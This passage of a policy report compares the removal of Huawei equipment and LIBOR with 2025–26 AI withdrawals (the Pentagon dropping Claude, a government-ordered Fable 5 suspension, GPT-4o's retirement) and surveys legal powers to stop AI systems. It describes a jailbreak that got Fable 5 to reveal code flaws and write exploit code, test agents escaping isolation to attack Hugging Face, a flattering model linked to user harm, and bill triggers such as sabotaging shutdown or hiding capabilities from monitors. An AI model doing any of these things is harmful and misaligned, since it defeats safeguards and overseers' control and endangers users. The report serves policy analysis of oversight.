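The government postponed two of the deadlines because the pandemic and equipment shortages had delayed a few operators, which might have had to risk outages to meet the original dates. It still expected most firms to meet those dates. Operators that break the rules can be fined up to 10% of turnover, or £100,000 a day for a continuing breach.

BT missed even the later date for the core. It had moved more than 99% of core traffic off Huawei equipment, but its 2G and 3G services still used it, according to ITPro's *BT misses key Huawei kit removal deadline*. By March 2026 it had removed Huawei from its 5G radio network and from most of its 4G network. BT's technology chief, Greg McCall, said the company had "removed that vendor from our 5G network and built it again", according to The Mainstream's *BT CTO says Ericsson and Nokia stepped up after Huawei exit*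 (2026).

BT's progress is easier to establish than the industry's. The telecoms regulator, Ofcom, collects information from operators and reports to the minister, who decides whether they have complied. When asked in 2026 whether the four big mobile companies had met each stage, Ofcom replied that it did not hold that information and warned that national security exceptions might apply to future requests (*Freedom of Information request*, 2026). Customers have probably noticed the work. *Huawei swap-out blamed as London 5G lags UK rivals* (Tarre, 2026) reports an analyst's view that the replacement has contributed to weaker 5G in London.

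### The American replacement programme

In the United States, small and mostly rural carriers had bought much of the Chinese equipment because it was cheap. In 2020 Congress set up a programme, commonly called "rip and replace", to pay carriers to remove, replace and destroy equipment from Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese firm. Carriers with up to two million customers had priority for the money.

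Congress voted $1.9 billion to replace Huawei equipment before anyone had counted the cost. Approved estimates came to $4.98 billion, so the FCC, the American telecoms regulator, offered the small carriers roughly 40% of their approved costs. The law still gave each carrier only one year from its first payment to finish the whole job. The FCC was already granting six-month extensions in 2023 (Open Legal Blog Archive, *FCC Grants Batch of Reimbursement Program Completion Deadline Extension Requests*, 2023).

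In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion from the Treasury and ordered it to auction unused radio licences. The FCC borrowed the money in March 2025, raised the small carriers' funding to 100% of their original estimates, and gave them until 8 May 2026. The auction in June 2026 brought in $3.572 billion, and by September the FCC had repaid the loan early, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* (2026).

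Carriers then made quick progress, but too late to meet the deadline. They had finished 13 of the 126 small-carrier projects by the December 2025 report and 53 by June 2026. By the end of May the government had approved $1.49 billion in claims, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026), which was less than Congress had originally provided. Part of the gap exists because carriers claim for costs after they incur them. The gap also suggests that the promise of full funding mattered as much as the cash, since a carrier that cannot pay for a whole new network has good reason not to start dismantling the old one.

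Of the carriers that filed updates that spring, 35% reported trouble getting equipment, twice the share six months earlier. About 15% lacked workers, 15% blamed the weather and 11% were waiting for permits or access to sites. Most carriers that had not finished the work got extensions, and 8 November 2026 became the new deadline for most recipients. The FCC also began refusing some requests. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Rejects Rip-And-Replace Extension Requests* (2026) names WorldCell Solutions, which had received an extension in 2023, among the carriers it refused.

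A few projects will run into 2027. Level 3, a larger company that received nothing until Congress added money, has until 27 May 2027 and will get less than 30% of its approved costs. NfinityLink has until March 2027. Its new core equipment did not support the software it needed, and a second supplier quoted a wait of up to a year because data centres were buying the same hardware.

Removal also has to include disposal, or the equipment could end up in another network. In October 2026 a Utah provider agreed to pay $11,000 because it could not confirm that it had destroyed its Chinese equipment, according to Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear*.

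### End dates, compensation and hard cases

Officials moved deadlines in all three cases, but in different ways. The FCA and the British government changed the dates for particular rates or parts of the network and left the others in place, so most users still had a fixed date to plan for. The FCC based each carrier's deadline on the date of its first payment to that carrier, then considered extension requests one by one. Carriers that had seen others win extensions could reasonably expect the same, at least until the refusals in 2026.

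The dates for ending new use and for final removal both matter. Britain told operators to stop buying Huawei 5G equipment from the start of 2021, seven years before the deadline for removing it all. Supervisors waited more than four years after Bailey's speech to end new use of dollar LIBOR, and exposure grew in the meantime. An earlier ban might have been hard to enforce while SOFR contracts were scarce, but it would have left fewer contracts to convert.

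The British and American removal programmes are a poor test of whether the state should pay, because the companies' circumstances differed. BT could absorb a £500 million cost and was already upgrading its network, while a rural American carrier might have had to switch off masts that no other company would replace. The American case does show the danger of requiring companies to do all of the work while promising them only part of the money. Governments that order the removal of other kinds of supplier must also decide whether to pay, including the Pentagon, which in 2026 set out to remove an AI supplier from military systems.

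Replacing LIBOR needed no public compensation fund because the switch mainly threatened to move money from one side of a contract to the other, and an adjustment to the new rate could offset that. Firms still paid for lawyers and new software. Replacing Huawei equipment on a mast uses up new equipment and labour, so somebody has to bear the cost whatever formula is used.

The hard cases differ in the same way. Congress could convert every stranded bond on one day because a bond needs only a replacement interest rate. According to the FCC's *Streamlined Resolution of Requests* (2026), Copper Valley Wireless in Alaska had removed all its Chinese equipment by the summer of 2026 but needed an extension to December to connect two gateways in its new core, which had arrived late and depended on two other organisations' systems.

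Letting old equipment wear out is sometimes cheaper than replacing it. In 2020 BT's broadband network had about 70,000 roadside cabinets that used Huawei technology, and BT expected to keep them until fibre lines to each home made them obsolete. The $149 trillion of dollar LIBOR contracts due to mature before June 2023 were also left to run out. Unlike those contracts, the cabinets have no fixed end date and will stay until BT finishes its fibre network.

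## Removing an AI model already in use: cases from 2025 and 2026

LIBOR and Huawei's equipment had been in use for years before regulators ordered their replacement. Large language models, the AI systems that write text and computer code, spread widely only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, but some users already find a particular model hard to give up. Three withdrawals in 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how hard. The US Defense Department told its staff to stop using one company's models, a different government order cut off all users of a new model in one evening, and OpenAI retired a model that many people had grown attached to.

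### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude AI models, announced a $200 million contract with the Defense Department in July 2025. Claude became the first AI model approved to run on classified military networks. It was also part of the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that analyses intelligence and helps the military select targets.

Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on using Anthropic's model, Claude, for all lawful purposes. Relations worsened after American forces used Claude in the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) quotes a senior official who said that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir about the raid in a way that implied disapproval.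 The official, speaking in mid-February, expected a break to require "an orderly replacement".

On 27 February 2026, about an hour before the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic to back down, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). Shortly after the deadline, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security and ordered military contractors to stop doing any business with it. He allowed six months to hand the work to another provider, Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reported. The formal designation followed in early March. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company saw "no choice but to challenge it in court", according to Fortune (2026).

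### Six months to change models

Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI signed a deal to put its models on the military's classified networks, Scientific American reported. But the contract did not put those models into working systems. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that on 17 March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to start moving away from the Anthropic products American forces were using in Iran. The war there had begun the day after Trump's order, so the military was removing the software while using it in combat.

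A Reuters report that Air Force Times carried on 19 March describes what had to change besides the model:

- Security officials had to recertify each affected system for military use. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, said that replacing an existing system with a new one could take 12 to 18 months to certify.
- Maven relied on prompts and workflows that programmers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software around another model.
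- Staff had made their own agents, AI programs that carry out a series of steps unaided, to search large amounts of data. Changing supplier meant losing them.
- Developers lost Claude Code itself, which they used widely to write software.

Scientific American noted that operators also had to unlearn habits they had formed with Claude. Some staff went back to older methods. One official told Reuters that people were now using tools such as Microsoft Excel to query large datasets by hand, a job Claude had been doing.

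Many users resisted. An IT contractor said that career technical staff hated the order because they had "finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". The contractor rated Claude best and complained that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. A Pentagon technologist said colleagues were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building workflows on Claude. One federal agency's chief information officer also planned to delay, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the six months ran out. Contractors had to choose between committing to a new supplier and removing Claude in a way that would let them bring it back quickly.

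That uncertainty slowed the work, as repeated extensions probably did for the American carriers replacing Huawei equipment. People who think an order may lapse have good reason to do as little as possible to carry it out. But the Pentagon could put more pressure on its staff than the telecoms regulator could on rural carriers. One official said people were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this".

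The Pentagon also told contractors to assess and report how much they relied on Anthropic, but only after it had ordered the removal. Banks prepare this kind of assessment before any failure.

On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also reports his claim that the Maven work had moved months earlier. The deadline, six months after the formal designation, had passed about a week before he spoke, so even by his account the department would finish roughly a month late.

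This was still much faster than Saunders had predicted. He was estimating the time for a wholly new system, whereas much of the Pentagon's work was putting a different model into existing software. Vincent calls the migration fast-tracked, so officials may also have shortened their usual checks.

### Whether the military lost anything

Michael said the transition had "been great". He said people using Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, told CBS on 11 October that Claude had "already been replaced" with no operational impact. The department now used models from OpenAI, xAI and Google, along with models such as Nvidia's Nemotron that anyone can download and run.

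Both men had an interest in saying so. Michael had led the failed negotiations with Anthropic, and Palantir's Maven-related contracts could be worth more than $1 billion. Sankar also told CBS that customers' freedom to switch models was driving Palantir's commercial growth.

Press reports in October said Claude had stayed in Maven past the deadline. That contradicts Michael, who had said in September that all the Maven work had moved long before. It also contradicts Sankar if Claude was still there the day he spoke.

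The accounts of harm are also thin. Most come from anonymous staff and contractors in March, when the change had barely started and people were bound to find it frustrating. In September an official told Vincent that Claude on a home computer did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official was comparing Claude with GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform, and blamed the platform's inability to build agents, read the official's inbox or connect to other software. Much of the gap would have remained even if GenAI.mil had run on Claude.

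The removal caused no visible harm partly because the Pentagon kept using Claude during the phase-out, including in the war with Iran. This overlap kept the service going, much as a bridge bank does. "No operational impact" may therefore fairly describe a removal that took more than six months, but it is little evidence of what an overnight removal would do.

Michael said the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on one model, "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic", because any supplier might fall behind its competitors.

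### Two court rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a risk under two laws, so the company challenged the designations in two courts. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that contractors stop dealing with the company.

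A month later the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation, two to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the designation reasonable because Anthropic would not let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. Anthropic said it disagreed with the decision and might ask the full court to review it.

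The rulings left the Pentagon free to exclude Anthropic from its own contracts but not from the rest of the government or from defense contractors' other business. They came too late to affect the removal much, because a government can carry out an order to remove a supplier faster than courts can review it. By Michael's count, nine-tenths of the classified work had already moved when the appeals court ruled, and a decision for Anthropic would not have moved it back. Arthur Andersen had the same problem on a larger scale when the Supreme Court overturned its conviction three years after its clients had left.

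Katsas worried that a supplier's software might stop without warning. Three months earlier, Anthropic's newest models had stopped without warning on the government's orders.

### Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted organisations that defend computer systems. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5 was Anthropic's most capable widely released model, was built to carry out long tasks on its own, and was available through Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services the same day.

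At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including its own employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the directive came from the Commerce Department. It took effect at once. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a law article on how to interrupt AI systems, cites an Axios headline that gave the notice as 90 minutes.

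Regulators also close banks at about that hour on a Friday, but by then they usually have a buyer, staff waiting in a nearby hotel and a message telling customers what will work on Monday. Fable 5's customers learned of the suspension from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which said the company's other models still worked. The obvious fallback was Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

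The government gave no details of its concern in the letter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the order to a report by researchers at Amazon who had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. According to Stan's *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (2026), Fable 5 refused to review some code for security problems, so the researchers asked it to fix the code instead, and it pointed out the flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

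Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed nothing special. When it gave the same material to weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, they found the same flaws. Anthropic argued that applying the government's standard to every developer would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

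About 100 cybersecurity professionals published an open letter on 15 June asking the government to reverse the ban. They included Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, Katie Moussouris of Luta Security and Joe Levy, chief executive of Sophos. They argued that the order took the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". Several of them run companies that could use such models in their products, but they know the work well enough to judge how ordinary the jailbreak was.

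The government's side is harder to assess because, as Perez notes, the directive is unpublished and its legal basis unstated. The main source on the order is therefore Anthropic, which wanted it lifted. Officials may have known more than they told the company. They may also have judged that a model designed to block access to its strongest hacking skills should not stay on sale once somebody had found any way around the block.

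Anthropic restored access in stages:

- 26 June: the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations.
- 30 June: it lifted the export controls on both models.
- 1 July: Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on Anthropic's own services, with the cloud platforms to follow.

Before this, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. When Fable 5 blocked a request, it told the user and passed the request to Opus 4.8. Perez points out that current rules on stopping AI almost entirely omit how a system should return to use, which in this case depended on evidence that the developer had fixed the fault.

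The directive concerned foreigners, but Anthropic could obey it only by cutting off Americans as well. The company had never needed to tell the two apart and had no way to do so.

### GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and several other older models from ChatGPT's menu without a government order. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model since May 2024. Existing GPT-4o conversations continued with GPT-5. Companies that had connected their own software directly to GPT-4o kept access to it.

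Users complained at once. Some had spent months adjusting their instructions to GPT-4o, and those instructions no longer gave the same results. Others had been talking to it as a friend or partner, missed its warmth, and described the change as a bereavement. The replacement, GPT-5, was also supposed to pass each question to a faster or a more careful version of itself. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that this switching had failed for part of the first day and made the model seem much less intelligent.

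Within about a day, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and it soon returned to their menus. Free users did not get it back. Altman wrote that removing models so suddenly, when users depended on them for their work, had been a mistake. He also promised plenty of notice before any later retirement.

On its second attempt, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, as it had announced on 29 January. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates users' attachment to GPT-4o, because only paying subscribers, a small minority, could choose it. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so even 0.1% could have meant several hundred thousand people. Users again organised petitions and online protests, but OpenAI did not change its mind. Two weeks was also short notice, given Altman's promise.

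The users who protested most were not always the best judges of whether to keep the model. In April 2025 OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. Families later sued the company, alleging that conversations with GPT-4o had contributed to suicides. If those claims are right, the model's agreeableness made it hard to remove and was also a reason to remove it. Some of GPT-4o's strongest defenders may have been users it was harming, whereas Horizon had critics among the people who worked with it every day.

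### What made removal hard

The three withdrawals differ in almost every respect, which makes them useful to compare but hard to generalise from.

| | Claude at the Pentagon | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-4o in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in use | About eight months from the contract to the order | Three days | Almost 15 months before the first removal, 21 before the second |
| Substitutes | Models from OpenAI, xAI and Google, once certified | Older Claude models and competitors' models | GPT-5 and its successors |
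| Notice | Six months | About 90 minutes | None in 2025, two weeks in 2026 |
| Who decided | The president and the defense secretary | The Commerce Department, though Anthropic extended the order to all users | OpenAI |
| What broke | Workflows, staff-built agents, certifications | Access for security teams and other customers for 19 days | Users' tested instructions and, for some, a companion |
| Result | About 90% removed after six months, with the rest disputed | Restored with stricter safeguards | Restored within days, then retired |

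How hard a model was to remove depended less on its ability than on what people had built around it. Fable 5 was the most capable of the three, yet customers could return to the models they had used the week before. Anyone who had rebuilt a product around it in those three days would have had more trouble. The Pentagon had used Claude for less than a year, but by then officials had certified particular systems and staff had written agents that they could not simply move to another model. Google made a similar argument about Chrome when it told the court how many other Google services the browser needed.

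Advance notice had mixed effects. Six months' notice gave the Pentagon time to build a replacement, but it also let some staff put off the work in the hope of a settlement. OpenAI removed GPT-4o without warning in August 2025 and restored it after users protested. By the time OpenAI announced the second removal, most users had moved to newer models. The half-year when GPT-4o and the newer models were both available probably helped more than the two weeks of formal notice.

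When the developer made the decision, users could pressure the company directly because they could cancel their subscriptions. The cybersecurity experts had no such leverage over the Commerce Department, which lifted its order only after Anthropic had changed the product. Pentagon staff could delay but had no say in the decision. Any law giving officials a standing power to shut down AI systems would need a way to hear from users quickly, because most of the harm to users comes in the first days after a shutdown.

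The two orders against Anthropic also show that customers can do little to predict a withdrawal. In February the government punished the company for restricting its models too much, and in June it suspended two of them because their restrictions were too weak. Even a hospital that had chosen Claude carefully could not have foreseen either order from its own use of the model.

### Other strong models were always available

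In all three cases people moved from one strong model to another, and nobody had to do without AI altogether. The withdrawals therefore tested whether users could change models or suppliers, and mostly they could. Andersen's clients were in a similar position in 2002, when they had four comparable firms to choose from.

A fault or legal order that affected every strong model at once would be harder to handle, because customers could not switch suppliers. Developers train their models in similar ways, and a jailbreak that works on one sometimes works on others. Anthropic defended Fable 5 by arguing that competing models could produce the same results. If officials had accepted that argument and still considered the results dangerous, they would have had a reason to suspend the competing models too. Had they done so, only customers who had kept a way of working without AI could have carried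 on.

The Pentagon staff who went back to Excel are the nearest thing to evidence about that situation. They could still do the work by hand, at least in some cases, and one official called the change wasteful but did not call it impossible. But they had relied on Claude for only a few months and had learned the job before then. People who join an organisation after it adopts AI may never learn to do the work without it.

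None of the cases involved a service whose failure the public would quickly notice, such as ambulance dispatch or card payments. Military targeting matters at least as much, but outsiders cannot see whether it got worse, and those who can have mostly spoken anonymously or to defend their own decisions. All three models had also been in use for only a short time. The Post Office had used Horizon for about 26 years when it chose Accenture to take over the system, while GPT-4o lasted less than two years in ChatGPT. AI developers replace their models so often that customers get regular practice at switching, which may keep any single model from becoming as entrenched as Horizon. Frequent replacement could still make organisations more dependent on AI models in general, because each new model is usually better and takes on more of the work.

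## Who has the power to order an AI system stopped

No American law written for AI gives an official the power to halt a system that is already running, so in June 2026 the Commerce Department had to use an export-control order against Fable 5. A month later, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, had to stop an attack by AI agents on its own. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards when about 1,200 agents that it had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face over the open internet. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, Perez recounts, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

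### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez, a law professor, studied how often anyone stops an AI system that is doing harm, and what is missing when nobody does. He used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms run by a nonprofit. Using definitions he had fixed in advance, two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classified 1,400 incidents by what had stopped the system, if anything, and what could have.

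The models agreed in about 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Perez settled some disagreements by his own judgement and the rest by fixed rules, under which the closest cases counted against his argument. He dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

Nothing interrupted the harm in 972 of these cases, about 80%. Perez does not count a withdrawal as a stop if the harm is already over. For example, a Silicon Valley shopping mall put its security robots away within days of one colliding with a small child, but he recorded no stop because the robot had finished its patrol first.

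Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 of the 241 cases in which the harm was stopped, as Microsoft did in 2016 when its chatbot Tay began posting racist messages. Government agencies ordered 58 stops and courts ordered 41. Platforms or cloud providers cut off another 34 systems. An automatic cut-off inside the system, the closest equivalent to a kill switch, stopped the harm in only 32 cases.

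In 340 of the 972 cases without a stop, somebody already had the means to stop the system. In the other 632, a stop was possible, but nobody had put the means in place. Perez judged that 506 of these cases lacked legal authority and 126 lacked the technology. One of his examples of missing authority is COMPAS, software that American courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Critics documented its errors and racial skew, and defendants challenged it in court, but no institution had the job of suspending or withdrawing it.

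The pattern reverses for physical harms and for agents that act on their own:

| | Legal authority missing | Technology missing | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Harm to society | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Harm from information | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Systems that do not act on their own | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Systems that assist a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
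| Agents | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The overall figure of 80% for missing legal authority depends heavily on one rule. Perez told the models to treat harm from AI-generated content that spreads on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap, because he thought the main thing missing was a duty to take the content down. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases. Counting them all as missing technology would cut the legal share to 41%. Perez tests a narrower change affecting 78 cases, which leaves the share at 68% or more, and he acknowledges that the classification matters a great deal.

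The reversal for agents is based on only 35 cases. Fifteen of the 30 agents with missing technology were vehicles, eight were robots and six were software, so the study is weak evidence about agents like the ones that attacked Hugging Face. Perez did not plan this breakdown in advance, and the models agreed less often on a system's autonomy than on what had stopped it. He rechecked 24 of the harder cases where the models had agreed, and changed five.

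The database includes only reported incidents. An operator who switches off a faulty system before it hurts anyone seldom makes the news, so the 80% figure for incidents without a stop probably overstates how often people fail to act.

### Seven laws out of forty

Perez also surveyed forty statutes, standards, international agreements and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding rule on stopping, whether a power to order a halt, a duty to carry one out or a duty to build in the means. They are the EU AI Act, a Californian statute, two Chinese regulations, two Korean acts and Vietnam's AI law. Only the EU act, Vietnam's law and one of the Korean acts cover stopping a running system. The other four apply to a service or its use. California's statute, for example, requires a company to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has altered the system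 so that it can no longer label its output as AI-made, but other customers can keep using the system.

In Korea, the head of any central government agency can ask a company to activate an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to life, and the company must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the responsible minister can only recommend that companies build such a function, so a company that receives a request could have no way to comply. Vietnam's law is more complete because it requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and also lets the authorities order a suspension.

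Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have policies under which they would delay or withhold a dangerous new model. None of the policies provides for halting a model already in use.

Most of these rules assume one place to stop a system, but Perez lists six for an AI agent: the model, its connections to other software, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the processors and the power supply. Different firms usually control them. If the developer stops the model from answering, the agent's program may still carry out instructions it has already received. If the customer blocks one tool, the program may find another. None of these stops can take back an email the agent has sent or a payment it has made.

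### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act gives several parties the power to stop an AI system. Most of its provisions on stopping apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan.

- **Overseers.** The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must let the person overseeing it interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts "in a safe state".
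- **Deployers.** An organisation using the system must suspend it if there is reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also tell the provider or distributor and the national regulator.
- **National regulators.** They can require a company to correct, withdraw or recall a dangerous system within 15 working days at most, and can act themselves if it does not.
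- **The European Commission.** It can require the developer of a general-purpose model, the kind behind chatbots, to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A regulator can stop a running system only by ordering a recall, which the Act defines to include disabling the system's use. The regulator cannot press the overseer's stop button or order anyone else to press it. The Act does not define "a safe state."

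A hospital that suspends a system cannot make other hospitals stop using it. It must judge the danger from the provider's instructions and cannot inspect the model. The duty to act can also pass to a firm that does not run the underlying model, because a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it legally becomes the provider. The firm that still runs the model then owes the new provider information and reasonable technical access, but the Act ties this help mainly to proving compliance and does not mention stopping the system.

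### The AI Kill Switch Act

US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 that would create an American power to order an AI system shut down. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at American cloud prices. It would apply to companies that offered such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

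Covered companies would have to be able to stop the model from running, end users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. They would have 15 days to report an incident. The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, could order any of these steps after determining that one of four things had happened outside structured testing:

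1. The system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
2. It did something its developer or operator did not intend, which killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in damage.
3. It hid a capability, intention or action from a mechanism for monitoring or stopping it.
4. It pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

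The fine could be $2 million a day for breaking the rules and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. A company that earned the minimum $500 million a year would take in about $1.4 million a day, so the larger fine would ruin it. One that earned $50 billion a year would take in $137 million a day and could afford to defy the order for some time.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) gives the Hugging Face attack and the Fable 5 suspension as reasons for the bill, but the bill as written might have covered neither. The Hugging Face attack involved OpenAI agents in an internal test, and the bill exempts incidents during testing. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) adds that the test used a model OpenAI had not released, while the bill covers systems offered to others. A lawyer could reply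 that the test ended when the agents escaped, since the bill defines red-teaming, or adversarial testing, as taking place in a controlled environment. Researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but nobody had reported a death, large losses or a model pursuing its own goals.

The fourth trigger could also be very broad, since any agent that misunderstands an instruction is arguably pursuing a goal its operator did not intend. The bill's examples are more serious, such as a model obtaining its own weights (the numbers that training produces) without permission, but they do not limit the definition. Orders must be proportionate to the incident, which leaves the Secretary considerable discretion.

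The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* reports that critics worry officials could use the power as a political weapon. The Secretary belongs to the administration that blacklisted Anthropic, and a federal judge later found part of that campaign to be unlawful retaliation. The bill offers some protection, because the Secretary must report the reasons for an order to Congress and the company can go to the D.C. Circuit. But the company's first appeal is to the Secretary who issued the order, and the order stays in force during that appeal.

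The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November 2026. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. Otherwise the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The British proposal on data centres

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with support from Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent members. The amendment, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (UK Parliament, 2026), would allow regulations that let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system it hosts. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that AI had helped to compromise an important computer network and that this posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services.

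The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate. Data centre operators would need the equipment to carry out an order and a secure line to the government, and they would have to hold regular emergency exercises. If officials stepped in because an operator had broken these rules, the operator could ask the High Court to change or cancel the requirements or to award compensation.

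Closing a data centre to stop a model may also shut down payroll or hospital records for unrelated customers. A British order would probably not cover a model that runs in a data centre abroad, even if a British hospital uses it over the internet.

A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds* reported that the government had not endorsed the amendment. The Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones then proposed similar powers in the House of Lords, calling them a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

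In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, announced that the government would set up a specialist capability to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. On 19 October the government tabled its own amendment, meant to help it understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed rules to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes the amendment as giving the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their products, wherever they are based. A minister deciding whether to order a shutdown would need the kind of information these inspections and tests could provide. The bill returned to the Commons on 24 November, when MPs voted on changes made in the Lords, as Ayes and Noes'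 *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)* (2026) records.

### Deleting models and suing to halt development

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices as well as competition, has made companies destroy AI models. Everalbum, which ran a photo app, trained a face-recognition model on its users' pictures without proper consent. Because deleting the pictures would have left the company with the model, the FTC ordered it in 2021 to delete "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" the data. A 2024 court order required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete models built from images it had collected for facial recognition and to stop using the technology in its shops for five years.

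Both companies had to swear that they had obeyed, but outsiders cannot easily check. Anyone with access can copy a model's weights quickly, and further training can make the copy hard to recognise. The public did not depend on either company's model. Deleting a widely used language model would be much more disruptive, because other businesses may have built products on it.

On 12 November 2026 the advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings by the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

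Unlike most quo warranto suits, this one does not need a willing attorney general. But private plaintiffs can use California's main unfair-competition statute only if they have lost money or property, which is hard to show when the harm they fear lies in the future. The executives' warnings show that they take the danger seriously, but do not prove that any particular practice is unlawful now. A judge would also have to define which models count as the most advanced, and an order would bind only the five defendants. A win would not take away the models people already use, so this case threatens existing services less than the other powers do.

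### Evidence, continuity and restart

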